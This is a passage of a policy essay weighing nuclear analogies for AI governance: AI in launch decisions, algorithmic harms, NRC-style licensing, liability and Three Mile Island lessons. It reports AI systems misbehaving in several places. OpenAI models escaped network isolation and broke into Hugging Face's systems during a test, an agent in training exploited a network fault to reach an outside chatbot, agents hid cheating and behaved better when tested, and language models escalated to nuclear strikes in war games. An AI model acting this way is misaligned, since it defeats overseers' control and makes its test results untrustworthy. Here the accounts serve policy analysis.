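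One weakness is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. A leader can understand the figure of a million deaths without grasping what it means. Another is narrow attention, which in a crisis can lead leaders to focus on saving troops or ending a war and overlook famine and a ruined climate, which are more remote and harder to picture.

Slovic and Lin support this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could continue the ground war or use a nuclear weapon on a city. Using the weapon would end the war sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million.

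| What participants saw | Support for a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Only a strike killing 100,000 civilians | 31.6% |
| Only a strike killing 2 million civilians | 27.6% |
| Both strikes side by side | about 40% for one or the other, including 5.1% for the strike killing 2 million |

Support fell by only four percentage points when the strike would kill twenty times as many people. When participants saw both strikes together, hardly anyone chose the larger one, but overall support for using a nuclear weapon rose because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate. The full study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), also found that people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose.

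Slovic and Lin then consider AI, which can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than leaders can digest them. Some of these will be false or lack context. In one of their examples, an AI system correctly detects that an enemy's mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official thinks the enemy may be preparing to attack. If the official put forces on alert, the enemy's sensors might detect that, and each side could keep frightening the other, with AI leaving less time between the steps.

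The experiment is good evidence that accurate casualty figures do not guarantee a sensible decision. But its participants were members of the public rather than presidents or generals, and it did not involve AI, so it does not show how much AI adds to the danger. It does suggest that if software drew up a president's list of options, adding an extreme strike could make a smaller nuclear strike more attractive, even if every fact about both were correct.

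Deliberate deception is a further problem. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, has warned that adversaries with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A leader who distrusts digital evidence might ignore true evidence that no attack is coming.

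### Who decides to launch

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no inspections and no definition of human control. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending it to all nuclear-armed states. If a joint statement proved too difficult, leaders could each declare that they did not intend to use AI in launch decisions.

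Critics of the alarm about AI and nuclear weapons doubt that any leader would want to let a machine decide whether to use the weapons. Control of nuclear weapons is among the greatest powers a leader has, and a machine's mistake could destroy the leader's own country. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* concludes that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon.

History mostly supports this reply. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could detect nuclear explosions and allow a retaliatory strike if the leadership had been killed, but officers in a bunker still had to take the final step. Keating recalls the better-known case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to pass on a computer's false warning of an American missile launch.

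A government might still want more automation, despite the danger, because an enemy may doubt that a leader would order a nuclear strike, and an automatic system would remove that doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

The reply is also narrower than the concern it answers. Slovic and Lin say that AI could cause a nuclear war by influencing what leaders believe, even if it never launches a weapon or recommends a strike. The 2024 statement would not have applied to the report on the Chinese ship, because that report concerned a conventional operation. Experts who spoke to Hirsh for *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) say it is increasingly hard to separate decisions about nuclear targeting and escalation from conventional ones. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American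 Scientists told Hirsh that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command.

Hirsh also describes war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University had five commercial language models play leaders. Most tended to escalate, in some cases to nuclear strikes. Those models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the games are poor evidence of what today's systems would advise. A group of Nobel laureates who met in Rome in July 2026 warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

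### Harm to civilians that is already on record

The other argument starts from damage AI has already done outside war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in response to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. They are academic AI researchers in Montreal and a vice president at Google, and they think governments should prioritise problems such as surveillance, biased decisions, lost work and disinformation. Their essay does not measure these harms, but other researchers and organisations have measured some of them.

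The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019, and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to decide which claims its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the program treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of higher risk. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software was only part of the cause, since the accusations began before it was used and officials chose to demand full repayment for small mistakes.

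*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program used patients' predicted medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. Of the patients it selected automatically, 17.7 per cent were Black, and the researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5 per cent without the bias.

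Newer systems have brought different harms. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit that collects reports of child sexual abuse material, received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and about 67,000 in 2024. The number of reports is not the number of victims, and companies may have become better at reporting, but an increase that large is hard to dismiss.

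The Dutch and American programs were simple compared with a frontier model. People who fear superintelligence often propose rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. Such a rule would not have covered either program, and neither would a rule for military AI.

### Whether small probabilities should count

Every harm on this list is far smaller than extinction, so Richards and colleagues also have to explain why extinction, a hypothetical harm, should not come first. They compare the argument from extinction to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence is, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by even a tiny probability is still infinite, so it outweighs any ordinary problem.

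This is a good objection to treating extinction as infinitely bad, but the case for taking extinction seriously does not depend on that. With about 8 billion people alive, a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify considerable effort to reduce the risk. Some people in the industry think the chance is far higher. Biddle notes that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts it at more than 10 per cent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about probability.

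Richards and colleagues think the probability is very low, partly because AI depends on people. They argue that a superintelligence would need mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping, and would need human workers until all of these were automated. That would take a long time, and people would have a chance to notice and intervene at each major step. If they are right, the first clear warning would come well before a catastrophe. The argument is weaker against a system that persuaded people to work for it. They respond that the first priority should be the manipulation and fraud that AI already makes possible.

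They also point out that governments spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, which could also cause extinction. But astronomers can estimate the chance of a strike from craters and sky surveys, while nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

### Nuclear winter as a comparison

*Today's AI Threat*, a Stanford essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that nuclear winter is a better model for AI than a sudden nuclear attack. It says the 2023 statement encourages people to imagine such an attack, with everyone either safe or dead. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight, and crops would fail even in countries that had not been bombed. The damage would spread through food supplies, trade and politics in ways that are hard to predict.

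The essay describes a similar pattern in AI. Disinformation makes people distrust each other, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and large quantities of AI-generated images and text weaken the shared sense of reality that democracy needs. Each effect may be modest, but they can add up.

The comparison has the practical advantage of treating damage as a matter of degree, which makes partial measures useful. Reducing the damage by a third would seem to matter little if the only possible outcomes were safety and extinction. The essay also warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race.

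Indirect harm is not necessarily smaller, however. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Xia and colleagues estimated that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly, and that the resulting famine could kill more than 5 billion. So someone who accepts the comparison with nuclear winter could still believe that AI might cause a global catastrophe.

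The evidence for the AI half of the comparison is also much weaker. Scientists can model how smoke affects sunlight and harvests, but they have had trouble isolating the effect of an algorithm on a society. Results on polarisation, for instance, are mixed. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the usual algorithm with a chronological feed for thousands of Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 American election. After three months, the change had not significantly affected those users' polarisation.

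### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

Some critics think talk of extinction is itself harmful. Muldowney (2026), in *AI apocalypse now?*, argues that the prospect of a spectacular future disaster hides the harm AI is doing now. Muldowney also suspects the motives of AI companies, which may want to shape the regulation of their own industry or to exaggerate a danger before selling products that protect against it. Such motives would be a reason to examine the companies' proposals carefully, but would not show that the danger is unreal.

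Richards and colleagues make the more careful version of this argument. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, researchers have limited time, and money spent on one problem cannot be spent on another. Public attention is also limited, and people tend to copy each other in deciding what to worry about.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to test whether warnings of catastrophe draw public attention away from present harms. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various harms. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as discrimination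 and misinformation. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the crowding-out claim, that one worry displaces another in people's minds. It is weaker evidence about whether one risk displaces another in laws and budgets. Drafting two bills at once is harder for a parliamentary committee than worrying about two things is for a person, and a few headlines are much less exposure than months of news coverage. A better test of the effect on institutions would track legislation, research grants and regulators' time before and after a surge of interest in extinction.

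Biddle's complaint about the Chinese ship is an example of the neglect that such a study might find. Calls for new laws followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, and several cases in which AI models had broken into companies' networks. Biddle thinks the ship incident got far less attention than it deserved. But the fear of rogue AI may also have helped the ship story spread. The news agency AFP's article on the ship, published in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), also discussed Coxon's resignation.

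Many people who worry about extinction reply that governments should address both kinds of harm, and some measures help with both. Richards and colleagues agree that AI should have no place in the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They also support research on detecting manipulation by AI, which would help against both today's fraud and a more capable system. But they object to making extinction from AI a global priority on the level of nuclear war or pandemics.

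The two aims sometimes conflict, though. Someone who fears a system beyond human control may want to stop companies from releasing the weights of powerful models, since nobody can recall them afterwards. Richards and colleagues warn that limits on open release could make AI systems less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market. A government that adopted such limits would need other ways to let outside researchers examine the models for bias and other present harms.

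## The case for regulating AI as nuclear power is regulated

Government inspectors work full time at every American nuclear power station, even though the stations are commercial businesses and some of what the inspectors see is secret. Some people want similar arrangements for AI, with the reactor rather than the bomb as the model. A reactor is a useful product that could do great damage, and its owner has to convince a regulator that it is safe before switching it on. If a frontier model is also useful but could do great damage, its developer should have to do the same.

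This view requires weaker assumptions than ranking AI with nuclear weapons does. Someone could hold it without thinking that AI is at all likely to cause extinction, as long as they think a serious accident is possible and would mostly harm outsiders. It would not satisfy people who think nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, unless the regulator was willing to refuse every application to build one.

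### What a developer would have to do

An American company has traditionally needed two permissions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to start it. Since 1989 it has also been able to apply for both at once. The company has to supply evidence that the reactor is safe, and it cannot start the reactor until the NRC has finished its review and is satisfied. By contrast, an American AI developer can generally release a model unless somebody finds a legal reason to stop it.

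| Stage | Reactor owner | AI developer under a similar system |
|---|---|---|
| Before building | Construction permit | Permission to train a model above some level of capability or compute |
| Before operating | Operating licence, based on a safety analysis | Permission to use the model internally and then to release it, based on a safety case |
| While operating | Resident inspectors | Outside evaluators with access to staff, records and models |
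| After an incident | Report to the NRC, within hours if it is serious | Report to a regulator, which warns other developers |
| After an accident | Compulsory insurance and an industry fund | Compulsory insurance, perhaps with a fund |

Permission to build would matter more for AI than for reactors, because a model can do harm during development, while a half-built reactor contains no fuel and cannot melt down. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A licence required only for releases would not have covered that model.

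Some works in Hatz's review propose other parts of the scheme. Stein and colleagues (2024) suggest that private auditors could check a developer's management and security under public supervision, while a public body ran the most safety-critical tests itself. Ortega (2025) wants developers to settle in advance which kinds of event they must report, which would make it harder for them to decide afterwards that an embarrassing event did not count.

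### Bengio's and Amodei's proposals

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy. They would also have to report all security incidents and carry liability insurance. In this short speech, Bengio did not specify who the experts would be or how much risk they should accept.

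The day before, Canada and 19 other countries had called for stronger oversight of AI in a joint statement, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Since many of the leading developers are American, a licensing system without the United States would not cover many of the models it was meant for.

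Dario Amodei has addressed that problem by writing for an American audience. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation with five elements, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
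2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or even training.
3. Evaluators based inside each company would have roughly the same access as its employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is much the same as the intelligence recursion that MAIM is meant to deter. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors.
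5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three elements resemble a reactor owner's safety analysis, the NRC's power to refuse a license, and its resident inspectors. The other two have no nuclear equivalent. The NRC has never had to limit how fast reactors improve, because reactors do not design their successors.

A power to block is also weaker than a licence, because the developer may be able to release a model without waiting for approval, and an understaffed agency could then let nearly everything through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a still weaker framework, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer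 could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only once CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. Amodei's outline is stronger because it gives the government a veto, but a bill would still have to say whether developers can release a model before its tests are finished.

Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing in June (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes the response outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything that passed.

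Anthropic has adopted some of the ideas voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving later ones, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could put the public at risk.

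### How a safety case works

The safety case is the main document in this kind of regulation. The term is mostly British, and American reactor owners file a "safety analysis report" that serves much the same purpose. The writer of a safety case starts with a claim, for example that a model will not help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. One might be that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, supported by tests in which biologists tried to get useful help from it. Another might be that filters would stop dangerous answers, supported by tests in which people were paid to get round them. A reviewer can then ask whether the main claim would still hold if the filters failed.

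AI companies already publish safety frameworks, which set out their policies for all their systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety case covers a single system. A developer could use it to decide whether to release a model, and a regulator could use it to check compliance. Putting the safety argument in writing also makes gaps in the reasoning easier to find.

People still have to look for the gaps in a safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. He found that the people responsible had treated it as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

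Unlike a reactor valve, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had altered their answers to hide their cheating. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a valve, and the writer of a safety case has to show that the model did not behave better because it recognised the test.

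OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in the autumn of 2026. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. On 18 November, the company introduced them in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the model.

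During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. An incident on 20 September suggests how much depends on what people do after an alarm. An agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

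The largest difference from nuclear practice is that OpenAI judges its own safety cases. An internal advisory group can review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them. The company has also invited assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on disputes and conflicts of interest. These assessors are in a weaker position than an NRC inspector, who has a legal right to enter the plant and whose employer can close it.

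OpenAI has since suggested requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact thresholds or how a developer would pass the safeguards check.

### An agency that promoted the industry it regulated

American nuclear regulation started badly, with one agency in charge of jobs that conflicted. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and its first priority was weapons. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to promote the new industry and to keep it safe. (The IAEA also promotes what it inspects.)

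The conflict soon appeared in a plan for an experimental reactor near Detroit. In 1956 the AEC's own committee of safety experts advised that too little was known to be confident the reactor would be safe at that site. The AEC kept the advice from the public and issued a construction permit anyway. Trade unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Five years later a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

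The AEC also kept quiet about how severe a reactor accident could be. In 1965 its experts updated an earlier estimate of the worst possible accident and found that the damage could be considerably worse than first estimated. The AEC did not release their work until 1973. By then public hearings had revealed that some of its researchers doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work.

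Weapons testing made the problem worse. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) describe how fallout from bomb tests turned people against radiation from both military and civilian sources. An agency running those tests would have struggled to reassure the public about nuclear power stations.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, while weapons and the promotion of nuclear power went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Some old habits persisted, and after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

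CAISI could face a similar conflict because it is part of the Department of Commerce, which exists to promote American business. This placement does little harm while CAISI only tests models, but it would be a serious weakness if the department had to refuse an American company permission to release a model during a race with China.

### Who pays after an accident

In the 1950s insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base premiums on, and electricity companies did not want to build reactors that could bankrupt them. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, but private insurers were offering only $60 million of cover. That year the Price–Anderson Act required reactor owners to buy this cover, added $500 million from the government and capped everyone's liability at the combined $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the estimated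 worst-case property damage.

Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Under the limits that applied from 2024, the payments after an accident would come in this order:

1. The owner's private insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 or so reactors in the scheme share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay only after an accident, in yearly instalments. This layer comes to about $15 billion.
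3. If the damage is greater still, Congress decides what to do. The law does not guarantee that victims will receive the rest.

An accident that did $5 billion of damage would therefore cost the owners about $47 million per reactor, on top of the private insurance. The Japanese government expects compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident to cost roughly $60 billion. Under the American scheme, a bill of that size would leave Congress to deal with about three-quarters of the claims. Three Mile Island, the biggest test so far, cost insurers about $71 million, so the owners have never had to pay into the second layer.

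Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The cap's value to owners depends on the chance of such an accident, which is hard to estimate. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 per reactor per year in 2008, while the economists Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes had earlier estimated $2.3 million. In return for the cap, owners give up most of their usual legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

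Trout (2024), also in Hatz's review, examines nuclear liability as a precedent for catastrophic AI accidents. The shared layer is probably the most attractive part because it would give each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. But the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, so each would have to promise $3 billion to match the nuclear fund.

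Deciding who should pay for an AI accident would also be harder. A reactor has one operator and a fixed location, whereas a model may have a developer, a second company that adapts it and a customer that connects it to a bank's computers. If somebody steals the weights, the model may also have users whom nobody can identify. A compensation fund would not help with human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the money. Insurance suits accidents of limited size, and the comparison with power stations assumes that AI accidents would be limited too.

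### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its reactors. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Thinking the reactor contained too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

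Guerra and Khlaaf emphasise how minor the individual equipment faults were. But the operators had poor information and too little training to recognise what was happening. An official study in 1975 had rated this kind of accident as one of the most likely. Only two months before the accident, the NRC had distanced itself from that study, which had serious technical faults.

The same thing had nearly happened before. In September 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn their owners, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. This is strong evidence for requiring AI developers to report near misses as well as accidents, and for making sure somebody passes the reports on.

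The industry responded in December 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each station about every two years. INPO does not publish the grades, but company heads learn how their companies compare, and the industry's property insurer takes the grades into account. INPO also collects incident reports and sends them to every plant.

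In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that the companies accepted this because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. They also had little to lose by sharing information, because most had regional monopolies at the time and did not compete for customers. AI companies share the first motive, but a developer that told its rivals exactly how a model had failed might also reveal how the model worked.

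INPO's inspections worked best with the government behind them. INPO spent years criticising standards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators had been sleeping in the control room and shut the plant down. INPO then wrote to the company's board blaming management, and the top executives soon left. An AI industry body could probably find problems a regulator would miss, but the nuclear case gives little reason to expect it could make a stubborn company fix them.

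### Whether regulation made nuclear power too expensive

Many supporters of nuclear power think the United States regulated it so strictly that hardly anyone could afford to build reactors. Construction did become much more expensive. According to the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 figures, reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about $1,300 per kilowatt of capacity, while those begun in 1976 and 1977 cost about $4,400, in 2006 dollars and excluding interest.

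Regulation was part of the reason. The rules changed while companies were building plants, particularly after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and the accident at Three Mile Island. Builders had to redesign systems and redo finished work, and high interest rates made the delays very expensive.

But the reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 had already cost about twice what their builders predicted. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and electricity companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. New orders had almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the reaction to it cannot explain why the market collapsed.

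Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020, *Joule*) found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision accounted for more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the increase. But the two causes are hard to separate, because strict rules about documents and quality checks create work for engineers and supervisors.

Costs can rise even after a regulator has approved a standard design, as they did for the two newer reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The project was expected to cost about $14 billion, but it cost more than $35 billion and finished seven years late. Construction started before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. South Korea built the same few designs repeatedly, and its reported costs fell, according to Lovering and colleagues (2016), although other researchers have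 questioned the Korean data. South Korea also licenses its reactors, so licensing does not always raise costs.

Nuclear power is therefore a warning about unstable rules more than about rules in general. An AI developer could plan for a three-month review, but planning would be much harder if the regulator changed the tests partway through. However, a regulator still learning about a new technology will want to change its tests, and AI is changing faster than reactors did in the 1970s.

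Strict licensing also harms people outside the industry. Companies that did not build reactors often burned coal instead, which pollutes the air. Slow approval of AI models could delay useful work in medicine. OpenAI or Google would also survive a long and expensive process more easily than a new competitor would.

### The loosening of nuclear rules since 2025

The Trump administration agrees with the critics of nuclear regulation. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to review all its regulations and to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor. An order in February had already given the White House budget office oversight of independent agencies' rules.

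The May order also challenged the basis of radiation limits. Regulators assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no completely safe level, so they expect companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The order called both ideas unscientific and told the NRC to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy on new limits.

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners. The Department of Energy started a pilot programme for test reactors that do not need an NRC licence. Under an agreement of October 2025, if the builder of one of these designs later applies for a commercial licence, the NRC will focus on risks that the department has not reviewed. In January 2026 the department removed the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle from its own rules.

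AI is one reason for the hurry. Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while a large reactor produces about 1 gigawatt. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* points out that nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years. Even with faster licensing, new reactors could not supply most of that power in time.

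Guerra and Khlaaf object that the 18-month limit applies even to designs with no safety record. They accept that the effects of low radiation doses are uncertain, but note that the main international scientific bodies still support the existing assumption and that the White House has offered no tested alternative. They also object to the choice of the Departments of Defense and Energy as advisers, because the departments may lack the expertise to set radiation limits and both have reasons to want AI to expand quickly. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* asks federal policymakers to reverse these changes.

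The objection about independence is more convincing than the one about speed. In December 2025 the NRC's staff completed their safety evaluation of an unusual sodium-cooled reactor that the company TerraPower wants to build in Wyoming. The evaluation took about 18 months, most of them before the May order. So a fast review of a new design is possible, at least for a construction permit. But if a regulator's members can lose their jobs for displeasing the president, outsiders can no longer tell whether they approved a reactor on the evidence. Congress abolished the AEC, which had a similar problem.

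Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise plans to have language models draft licensing documents. They argue that the point of licensing is for people to understand why a plant is safe, and that a machine-written document would not achieve this. The argument applies at least as well to an AI developer that let a model write its own safety case.

### What depends on slow, standard designs

Several parts of nuclear regulation would work much less well for AI, because AI companies replace their leading models within months, whereas a reactor usually runs for decades and changes little.

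Some nuclear safety practices, including design approval, depend on the technology changing slowly. The NRC can certify a reactor design once and let companies build it many times, and a review that takes years is worthwhile for a reactor that runs for sixty. An AI model would be replaced before a review of that length ended. Engineers estimate failure rates in nuclear plants from thousands of pumps and valves that have run for years, but such estimates would be less reliable for AI because the next model may fail in ways that the last one did not. If AI developers were inspected every two years, as INPO inspects nuclear plants, several generations of models would be released and replaced between visits.

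It is also unclear what an AI licence would cover. A reactor owner needs the NRC's approval for any change that could significantly affect safety. An AI developer may retrain a model after release, give it new tools or set thousands of copies to work together, and its customers can do some of this themselves. Requiring a new licence for every change would bring the industry to a halt, but if the regulator ignored all changes, the system in use might no longer be the one it had approved.

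Other features of nuclear regulation depend much less on the pace of the technology. A regulator can be independent of the industry's promoters whatever it regulates. Inspectors can work inside a company that releases a model every month, and may be more useful there than at a plant where little changes. Incident reports can circulate quickly, and a warning about one model may help developers whose models have similar faults. Even the burden of proof can stay with the developer, as long as reviewers have enough staff to answer within weeks.

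One adaptation would be to license the developer as well as the model. Britain does something like this with nuclear sites. The licence goes to a particular organisation, which has to show it is competent to run the site and then follow permanent conditions, including one that requires it to produce safety cases. An AI company could similarly have to prove that it can secure its weights, monitor its models and stop them quickly. Each new model would then need only a short review, and the regulator could suspend the company's licence if its safety work got worse.

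## The case that the comparison misleads

Most critics of the nuclear comparison still want governments to regulate AI. They think the comparison leads people to misjudge the danger or choose the wrong rules. These are separate mistakes, and an objection may concern either or both. A government could rank superintelligence with nuclear weapons and still expect an IAEA for AI to fail. It could also copy the IAEA's inspections for a technology it thought much less dangerous than a bomb.

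### A technology with too many uses

Kahn and Horowitz make the broadest objection in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Fission has few uses, and its most important use in world politics is the bomb. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. AI is useful in almost every industry, and they expect even armed forces to use it largely for purposes other than weapons, such as helping staff make decisions.

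Nuclear export controls work because suppliers have something other states need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Kahn and Horowitz think AI has no such input, and they doubt that chips can serve as one for long, as uranium does. They add that if openly available models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controls on the most advanced systems will miss most of the important uses.

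They also point out that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and having even one old bomb changes how other states treat it. But the value of AI depends on how well it works, as with engines or electricity.

This is a strong objection to copying nuclear institutions for AI as a whole, because no agency could inspect every use of AI. It is a much weaker objection to ranking AI with nuclear weapons, because people who do so mostly worry that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. Kahn and Horowitz accept that this might happen, although they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

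Governments can also strictly control one part of a general-purpose technology. Nearly every industry depends on chemistry, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention bans nerve agents and subjects factories that make related chemicals to inspection. A similar rule for AI would depend on separating dangerous models from useful ones.

Their comparison of AI to physics doctorates is less convincing. They argue that both are among several things that could help countries acquire weapons of mass destruction, and that "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons". But governments have sometimes restricted education for this reason. In 2006 the UN Security Council told states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would contribute to Iran's most sensitive nuclear work. A doctorate also takes years and trains one person, while a great many people can get advice from a model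 at once.

### Disagreement about the danger

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that the risk from nuclear weapons was known and quantifiable from early on. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the bomb did, and fear of nuclear war was one of the main reasons for founding the IAEA and agreeing the NPT. They find no hard scientific evidence of a comparable risk from AI, and warn that controlling AI too quickly could also do harm.

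Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, writes that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Stewart concludes from nuclear history that states act together only once they agree that a threat is real and agree on what it is.

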